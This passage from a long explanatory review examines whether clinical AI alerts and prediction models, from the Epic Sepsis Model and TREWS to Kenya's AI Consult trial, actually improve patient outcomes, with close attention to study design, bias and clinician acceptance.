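To use the formula, a hospital needs to know how many correct alerts are new. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, estimated this for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used records of 77,582 stays, 3,766 of them involving sepsis, at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians might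 suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
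|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So of every 79 patients with sepsis whom the model eventually flagged, it flagged only about 20 before a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments. The invented hospital is more favourable to the model, because 60 of its 160 correct alerts are new.

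*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives 87%, 63% and 53% as the shares of high-risk patients identified, but these figures appear to be AUROCs. The actual shares, given in the sensitivity column, were lower.

The model performed so much better late in a patient's stay partly because its inputs included antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed. Records also held less information early on, typically 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore tested a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

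An alert that follows one of these orders could still lead to earlier antibiotics. The first sign was most often a lactate test, which a doctor may order as a precaution without planning to treat sepsis. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs, the AUROC was still poor, at 0.55.

The second version of the Epic model does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues compared its predictions with the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture:

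| Second version of the Epic model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

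At the Oregon hospital, the apparent warning time shrinks by about two-thirds when it is measured against clinicians' orders instead of the formal definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the same version and found no significant loss of accuracy overall, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

The warning times at the four health systems may overstate how early the model detected sepsis, because clinicians saw its alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a blood culture, the study would count the model as detecting sepsis first, even if the doctor would have ordered the culture ten minutes later anyway. The study could also understate the model's accuracy, because its definition of sepsis, like the TREWS criteria, depended on clinicians' orders. If nobody treated a patient with sepsis, the study would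 count a correct alert as false, although these are the patients an alert could help most.

Timing is also central to evaluating newer systems. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes ICUGuardian, an AI agent that monitors intensive care patients and raises alerts about treatments they may need. Three intensive care physicians reviewed 46 of its alerts alongside the time each patient's treatment began. Forty-four alerts came before treatment, and the physicians judged most of the 46 appropriate, especially those raised up to six hours before treatment.

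The researchers suggest that ICUGuardian could therefore prompt earlier treatment. However, they found that patients' measurements at the time of an alert resembled those at the start of treatment. Doctors may have missed a need that was already visible, in which case the alert would have helped, or they may have noticed it and been waiting for a test result. Knowing when treatment started isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

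A count of correct, timely alerts in old records gives only an upper limit on the benefit. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes from using the model* (2020) explains that alerts at a given moment could have prevented, at most, the bad outcomes that later occurred among the flagged patients. The count can't be extended to a system that runs continuously, because once clinicians respond to an alert, the patient's later measurements change, and so do the later alerts.

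### The TREWS outcome study

Another approach is to compare outcomes for patients whose alerts clinicians accepted with outcomes for the rest. The best-known such comparison used TREWS, which was well suited to it because clinicians evaluated a high proportion of its alerts. Roy Adams and other developers of the system published the comparison in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics.

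Among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, 14.6% died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the others. After adjustment for differences in the patients' condition, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays. If prompt confirmation caused the whole adjusted difference, it would prevent one death for about every 30 patients.

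But clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to confirm. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives this as the reason that other differences between the groups could still explain some of the result. Patients with confirmed alerts more often had raised lactate. This alone should have made them more likely to die, so it can't directly explain their better survival. But raised lactate also made their sepsis easier to recognise, and doctors may treat recognisable sepsis quickly with or without an alert. Other patients may have had serious illnesses that made their sepsis harder to recognise and raised their risk of death.

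An invented example shows how large the resulting bias could be. Suppose an alert has no effect on any of 2,000 patients with sepsis. Half have a form that is easy to recognise, and 12% of them die. The other half have a form that is hard to recognise, and 24% die. Clinicians confirm 80% of the alerts for the first form and 40% for the second.

| Deaths when the alert has no effect | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise | All patients |
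|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 96 of 800 | 96 of 400 | 192 of 1,200 (16%) |
| Alert not confirmed | 24 of 200 | 144 of 600 | 168 of 800 (21%) |

The death rate is five percentage points lower among patients with confirmed alerts, even though the alert had no effect. This difference is slightly larger than the unadjusted gap in the TREWS study. Within each form of sepsis, the death rate is the same whether or not the alert was confirmed.

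Statistical adjustment is meant to remove this bias by comparing similar patients. In the TREWS study, adjustment reduced the gap from 4.6 points to 3.3, so the measured differences between patients accounted for more than a quarter of it. But adjustment can only use what the researchers measured. A record contains the lactate result but may not show that a patient looked grey and confused, which a doctor at the bedside would notice.

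Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a patient whose alert went unanswered for three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team. That patient might have received worse care in other ways too. The slow response would then be a sign of a strained team rather than the cause of a worse outcome, and persuading staff to answer alerts sooner would change little.

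The comparison also had no patients without alerts, so it can suggest that prompt confirmation is better than a delayed response or a dismissal, but not that having TREWS is better than not having it. Because all 6,877 patients had sepsis, the mortality figures leave out any harm to patients who were treated needlessly after a false alert.

People often leave out these limits when they describe the study. Freethink's headline says the system "has proven effective", although the article explains that the researchers reported only an association. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the work a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The result is still encouraging, since prompt confirmation could plausibly save lives by getting patients antibiotics sooner, but it can't be used to work out how many.

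### Letting chance decide who gets an alert

Random assignment avoids the problem because chance, rather than the clinician, determines which patients have a visible alert. Patients whose illness is hard to recognise are then about equally common in both groups. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare everyone assigned to alerts with everyone assigned to none, whether or not clinicians accepted the alerts. This analysis would correctly show no effect in the invented example.

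It helps to run the software in both groups and hide the alerts in one, as Samal and colleagues did with their blood pressure alert, so that researchers can see how much care would have happened anyway. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention to improve problem list completeness* reports another trial of this kind, with alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records. The researchers randomised doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. At one site, they could compare the care of patients who had a visible alert with that of patients who would have had one, such as how many heart disease patients had a cholesterol test.

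Clinicians' stated responses can make an alert look more effective than it is. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices With the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model* compares two alerts that recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug. The researchers checked each prescription against the patient's chart and concluded that clinicians' responses to the better alert would, on their own, have greatly overestimated its effect. Even the checked prescriptions could include some that clinicians had already planned.

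Comparing deaths only among patients diagnosed with sepsis can also mislead, because an alert can change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. After the hospital introduces an alert system, doctors also diagnose 25 milder cases that they would have missed, and one of those patients dies. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 17%, even if nobody's treatment has improved. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier before-and-after study of the Epic model. Counting every patient who triggered an alert, whether the alert was shown to clinicians or hidden, avoids most of this problem and also includes patients harmed by false alerts.

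Randomising individual patients on the same ward can create a further bias, because the two groups share the same staff. *Negative Spillover* (2023) discusses an intensive care trial that reported a fall of more than 50% in hospital deaths among patients monitored by an additional machine-learning alert. The alerts may have drawn nurses and doctors towards those patients and away from the control group.

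Suppose mortality would be 15% in both groups without the alerts. With them, it falls to 13% in the alert group but rises to 17% in the control group because staff have less time for those patients. The trial would find a benefit of four percentage points, yet the ward would have as many deaths as it would without the alerts. Nobody knows whether this happened in the intensive care trial. Randomising whole wards or hospitals makes it less likely, but researchers then need many wards or hospitals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

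### The effect on patients whose care changed

An intention-to-treat result averages over all patients, including many whose care the alert did not change. A small average effect could mean that earlier treatment helps little, or that it helps a lot but clinicians rarely provided it. The formula separates these possibilities, and a randomised trial sometimes can too.

Suppose a trial shows clinicians correct alerts for 1,000 patients and hides correct alerts for 1,000 similar patients. Clinicians give early antibiotics to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so seeing the alert led to earlier treatment for 20 in every 100 patients. Mortality is 14% in the first group and 15% in the second, a difference of one death per 100 patients. If that whole difference comes from the 20 patients treated earlier because of the alert, earlier treatment averted one death among those 20, or five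 per 100.

This is the complier average causal effect. *Treatment compliance and effectiveness of a cognitive behavioural intervention for low back pain* uses it in a trial of a psychological treatment that some patients did not fully attend, and recommends reporting it alongside the intention-to-treat result. For an alert, the "compliers" are the patients who get earlier treatment if the alert is visible but not if it is hidden. Nobody can identify them individually, because a patient who received early antibiotics when the alert was visible might have received them anyway.

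The calculation treats random assignment as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that researchers can use to isolate a treatment's effect. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* sets out three conditions. The assignment must be associated with the treatment, it must share no uncontrolled causes with the outcome, and it must affect the outcome only through the treatment. The difference between 60% and 40% satisfies the first condition, and randomisation satisfies the second.

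The third condition is the hardest to meet with alerts. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may check the patient more often, give fluids or call a senior doctor. If any of these saves a life, the calculation wrongly counts that as a benefit of the antibiotics. Researchers also have to assume that the alert doesn't delay anyone's treatment, but it could if staff wait for an alert before acting.

Dividing the average effect by the small share of patients treated earlier also magnifies its uncertainty. If one in five patients is treated earlier and the plausible range for the average effect runs from one extra death per 100 patients to three averted, the range among those treated earlier runs from five extra deaths per 100 to 15 averted. When an alert changes the care of only a few patients, a trial may need to be very large to show whether acting on it helps.

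A good result among these patients also does not guarantee that more acceptance would bring more benefit. Patients whose alerts clinicians now dismiss may have less to gain from them, or may be obscure cases with more to gain. A hospital could test this by showing the same alerts on every ward and randomly giving half of the wards a nurse who phones the doctor about unanswered ones. If patients on those wards did better, the extra acceptance would be a likely reason, though the nurse might also have helped in other ways.

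## Do patients do better when hospitals use early warnings?

In most of the largest studies of early warnings, fewer patients died when staff received them. Only some of these studies were randomised, and their results were not closely related to how often clinicians accepted the warnings. In a trial of blood-clot prevention in children, a disappointing result was mostly due to other problems, even though low acceptance seemed to explain it.

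### A blood-clot warning that doctors mostly declined

*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that estimates each child's risk of a blood clot in hospital. The researchers randomised children admitted to Vanderbilt's children's hospital in Nashville and analysed 17,427 stays. In the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) checked the records of children whose estimated risk reached 2.5%. If a child was suitable for heparin, a drug that prevents clots, the haematologist phoned or visited the ward team to recommend it.

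The ward teams followed this advice and started the drug in 74 of 287 stays (25.8%). Teams that declined often said the child was about to go home or would soon have a central line (a tube in a large vein) removed. Several teams feared bleeding, but only three of the 74 treated patients bled, all mildly.

Clots developed in 77 stays (0.9%) in the intervention group and 58 (0.7%) in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Walker and colleagues mainly blame the low acceptance rate, but their own counts make this hard to believe:

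| Intervention group | Stays | Clots |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stayed below 2.5% | 7,743 | 6 |
| Flagged, but no advice given | 687 | 55 |
| Ward team declined the advice | 213 | 9 |
| Ward team started the drug | 74 | 7 |

Even if every ward team that received advice had followed it, and the drug had prevented every clot in their patients, the intervention group would still have had 61 clots, three more than the control group. Patients whose teams received advice had 16 of the intervention group's 77 clots, about a fifth, while the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of about 40%.

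For most of the flagged stays, ward teams never received a recommendation to accept or decline. The haematologists worked on the trial only on weekdays, so they never reviewed 484 of the 974 flagged stays. They judged another 203 unsuitable, for example because the child was very premature or about to have major surgery. Reviewing stays at weekends might have prevented more clots than persuading more ward teams to accept the recommendations.

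Clots were also more common when the ward team accepted the advice (9.5%) than when it declined (4.2%). This difference may be due to chance, since there were only 16 clots, or teams may have accepted the advice more often for children at higher risk. In the TREWS outcome study, by contrast, patients did better when clinicians accepted the alerts.

### Sepsis alerts on Saudi wards

SCREEN, a 2025 trial by Arabi and colleagues, tested sepsis alerts on 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. A simple rule, not AI, triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours. Still, SCREEN is one of the largest randomised trials of any early warning, and its results are relevant to AI systems that deliver alerts in the same way.

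According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the researchers hid the alerts on all 45 wards at first, then made them visible on five more wards every two months, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Visible alerts went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both a nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge them.

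An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews gives the response rates. On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. Care changed for far fewer patients:

| Care of patients who triggered an alert | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
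| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (plausible range 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was clearly necessary because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when the COVID-19 pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On wards with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of patients on wards without them. But the whole benefit depends on estimating correctly how mortality would have changed over time without the alerts.

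The adjusted result also looks too large for the recorded changes in care. A 15% reduction would mean about 165 fewer deaths on the wards with visible alerts. Going by the raw percentages, roughly 330 more patients received early fluids and 370 more received antibiotics. If these treatments produced the whole benefit, they saved about one life for every two extra patients treated, which is hardly credible. Nurses may also have watched patients more closely after an alert, and doctors may have given some antibiotics sooner, which these counts don't include. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

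The alerts may have caused harm too. After adjustment, patients with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest and 20% higher odds of newly needing dialysis. The share of patients infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often infects people after they take antibiotics, rose from 0.5% to 0.6%.

### An icon based on nurses' concern

CONCERN, a machine-learning system, had a more striking result even though it didn't require any response. It looks for signs in the record that a nurse is worried about a patient, such as extra measurements and comments. Nurses can notice changes that vital signs miss, like a paler face or slight confusion. CONCERN turns the pattern of their notes into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which the whole clinical team can see. A doctor may therefore learn from a red icon what the nurse already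 knew.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States to show the icon or not. Both groups kept their hospitals' existing procedures for responding to deterioration. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients' risk of death was 36% lower on units with the icon (plausible range 22% to 47%). Sepsis was also slightly less common on those units, and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, perhaps because doctors recognised deterioration sooner.

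The way the researchers counted deaths could have exaggerated the benefit. Their analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it included a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. There were 181 such deaths with the icon and 265 without it. If the icon led doctors to transfer a patient who would otherwise have died on the ward, that patient would not be counted as a death, even if they died in intensive care the next day.

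The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted more families and doctors to discuss such orders, more dying patients would have been excluded from the icon group. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it might not explain much of the large difference. But the trial supports the claim that fewer patients died without an earlier emergency more strongly than the claim that fewer died overall.

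CONCERN's icon interrupted no one, so the result does weaken the case that a passive display is too easy to ignore.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, hides its warnings from ward staff to spare them alert fatigue. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start urgent treatment, transfer the patient or arrange palliative care. The remote nurse then checks that staff have followed the procedure.

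The model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate (49% sensitivity), but it produces only one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) examines the system's adoption at 19 Kaiser hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2019. The study was not randomised, because practical considerations decided the order in which most hospitals joined. It compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the system with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals not yet using it.

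At hospitals using the system, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% at hospitals not using it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower (plausible range 10% to 22%), or about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 ward patients. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so the system doesn't seem to have drawn staff away from them.

But it is unclear what saved those lives. Escobar found no clinically significant differences in monitoring, treatment or patients' resuscitation wishes, and could not determine exactly what clinicians did after each alert. A wider change in the hospitals' culture may have contributed, and so may extra staffing. Hospitals using the system had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own, and such nurses might help even without the software.

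### Paging the rapid response team in New Jersey

At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, the Epic Deterioration Index updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and pages the rapid response team directly when a patient reaches the highest-risk category. It doesn't send a page if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

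Nahass and colleagues published their evaluation in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. A statement from RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, gives the main results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. That is equivalent to the death rate falling from 23.1% to about 19.8%, so differences between the patients explain roughly a quarter of the raw fall. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

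The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in the hospitals over the same period could have contributed to the result. The hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts to the record. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

The automatic page also left room for human judgement. More than 60% of the high-risk stays still had no rapid response activation after the launch. The suppression rules probably explain some of these, but in others someone presumably decided that the patient didn't need the team.

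*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same index at Stanford with a stronger design. It compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The groups should be very similar apart from the alert, which prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to respond together. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

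That combined measure counts a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals wanted more calls. The Stanford result could mean that fewer patients deteriorated or that ward staff handled more of the problems themselves, but it does not show that fewer patients died.

### Does it help to bypass the ward?

The argument for sending warnings to a dedicated team is that patients then depend less on one busy nurse or doctor. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* points out that failures to rescue patients often occur because bedside staff don't raise the alarm. An automatic message to an outside team could be a backup, like those in industrial safety systems that prevent one failure from causing the whole system to fail.

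Two before-and-after studies support the idea that patients do better when hospitals use early warnings. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a Saudi hospital where ward nurses had calculated warning scores by hand and called the response team themselves. After monitors began sending the scores straight to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a similar change in two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and mortality fell from 8.1% to 6.5%.

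The randomised trials don't show the same pattern. Escobar describes an earlier trial by Kollef and colleagues that sent AI-style deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care didn't change. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes another trial of 19,116 patients by Bailey and colleagues. Alerts went to the nurse manager and made no difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care.

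| Study | Design | Who received the warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Randomised | Whole ward team | Lower, counting only first events |
| SCREEN | Randomised | Ward nurses and doctors | Lower only after adjustment |
| Bailey | Randomised | Nurse manager | No difference |
| Kollef | Randomised | Rapid response team | No difference |
| Blood-clot trial | Randomised | Haematologist, who advised the ward team | No clear difference |
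| Advance Alert Monitor | Staggered launch | Remote nurses, then rapid response nurse | Lower |
| RWJBarnabas | Before and after | Rapid response team | Lower |
| Subbe | Before and after | Rapid response team | Lower |

The only randomised trials with fewer deaths sent their warnings to ward staff. The studies in which a dedicated team seemed to save lives were all unrandomised, so their results are more likely than those of randomised trials to reflect other improvements. This weakens the case for dedicated teams but isn't strong evidence against them, because the Kollef trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a real benefit.

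Sending warnings to the ward can fail. Escobar cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which nurses largely ignored an automated warning score, and deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change. But a dedicated team can also complicate acceptance by adding people who have to agree. At Kaiser, the remote nurse, the rapid response nurse and the doctor each had to take a warning seriously. If each of them passed on or acted on 80% of warnings, only 51% would lead to treatment. The remote nurses' later checks may have led to treatment for some of the remaining patients.

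In the blood-clot trial, a specialist spoke to the ward team about every recommendation, but the ward team still decided whether to follow it and usually didn't. A dedicated team will probably help most if it can examine and treat patients itself, as a rapid response team can. None of these studies randomly sent the same warnings to ward staff in some places and to a dedicated team in others, so we can't separate the effect of who receives the warnings from the effects of the model, the training and the extra staff.

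Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials. They found mixed results in the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, and concluded that success depended on how well hospitals fitted the tools into their work. Tools that recognise patterns in images and other signals had more consistent benefits, but mostly in diagnostic accuracy, which is easier to improve than survival.

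### How much AI adds to a simple score

Many hospitals already use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can calculate by hand by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. If an AI model identifies few patients that NEWS would miss, most of an AI warning system's benefit must come from how staff respond.

Edelson (2024) compared three AI scores, including the Epic Deterioration Index, with three simpler scores at seven Yale hospitals. NEWS, one of the simpler scores, predicted deterioration significantly better than two of the AI scores, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

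A larger Danish study, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, used records from 15 hospitals to predict which patients would die within 24 hours. Its machine-learning model used laboratory results and medical history as well as vital signs. It ranked patients better than NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.90. But after subtracting a penalty for false alarms, the model correctly identified at most 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS.

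The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 and split the results by risk. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, gives the figures:

| Patients | Extra deaths correctly identified per 10,000, compared with NEWS |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 |
| Low risk (NEWS of 0 to 4) | 0.9 |
| High risk (NEWS of 7 or more) | 78.1 |

The headline is slightly overstated because the gain among low-risk patients was tiny but not zero. The figures are also the largest differences at any threshold the researchers considered, and they measure predictions in old records rather than lives saved.

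Still, most of the gain is in patients clinicians are probably already worried about. A NEWS of 7 means several vital signs are abnormal or a few are severely abnormal. Some of the 78 extra identifications would therefore be redundant, although a more accurate score could help a response team decide whom to see first. The machine-learning model added almost nothing for patients who look well, for whom an early warning could give doctors the most time.

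## Do patients do better when clinicians are given model diagnoses?

Clinicians who receive a model's diagnosis, or its criticism of their own, often write better diagnoses and treatment plans. It is much less clear that their patients end up healthier. Few trials have followed enough patients to find out, and the most direct test so far, in Kenya, found no clear benefit.

### The trial of AI Consult

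Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult, a decision support tool that ran on the language model GPT-4o and cost about four cents per patient. They tested it at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private provider, runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

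Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition, without knowing whether the clinical officer had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died.

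The clinical officers' notes did improve. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and when the officer had used AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the treatments the researchers checked hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment in either group. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the cost of running the model.

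### How the crude and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rates make AI Consult look slightly harmful, while the adjusted result makes it look helpful. This can happen when one group has more of its patients at clinics where failures are common, as in this invented example:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
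| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic. But most patients in the AI group attend the clinic with sicker patients, so the group has more failures overall. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

The Kenyan trial had a similar imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, that could explain the reversal. Differences between officers may also have contributed, because an officer with many patients and many failures has less influence on the adjusted result than on the raw count.

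The adjusted result is the better guide, but it is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that patients did better with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What clinical officers did with red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, which flag critical problems, and rated 918 (about 92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The counts published by Agweyu and colleagues also show how the response varied with the quality of the advice:

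| Physicians' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918 alerts) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers were somewhat selective, following at least part of the advice in 78% of the good alerts and 60% of the bad ones, though the 60% comes from only 42 alerts. But they were no more likely to follow the advice in full when it was good than when it was bad.

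The physicians considered 284 of the 1,000 decisions (28.4%) justified. These were 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, 86 of the 573 to follow it partly, and 18 of the 232 to reject it.

The low figure for partial adherence may be unfair to the officers. An alert can include several recommendations, and an officer might follow the important one and skip the rest. Officers may also have had unrecorded reasons. In the clinics' earlier study, Korom and colleagues heard complaints that the tool recommended drugs that were not available locally. The 206 cases in which officers did not act on good advice are harder to excuse, unless many of those officers had similar reasons.

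### Coaching clinicians to respond

Penda had struggled to get clinicians to use the first version of AI Consult. Launched in February 2024, it gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, like Shaked in Israel. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they made when they felt confident.

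Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the first version's most detailed advice, and found that clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of them. But in the 115 visits where the advice was potentially harmful, at least part of it appeared in the final notes 67 times (58%). Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

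The second version checks every visit automatically. Korom and colleagues studied its introduction across 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A random half of the clinicians at each clinic used it. For the rest, the software generated alerts but hid them. The researchers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not clinicians had the tool, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then began coaching clinicians individually, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

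Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes also found a larger benefit once the coaching had started:

| Errors with AI Consult, compared with no AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The first month's reductions could be due to chance. Coaching was also not the only change, since Penda rewrote the software that month to fix slow responses that had been delaying the advice. Still, the fall in unresolved alerts is among the best evidence that a hospital or clinic can raise acceptance without changing what the model recommends.

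Clinicians can also learn to clear the software's alerts without improving care. A red alert about a missing detail may disappear once the clinician types something in, and clinicians with the tool did write longer notes. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients reported little difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the question.

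### Would following more alerts have changed the trial?

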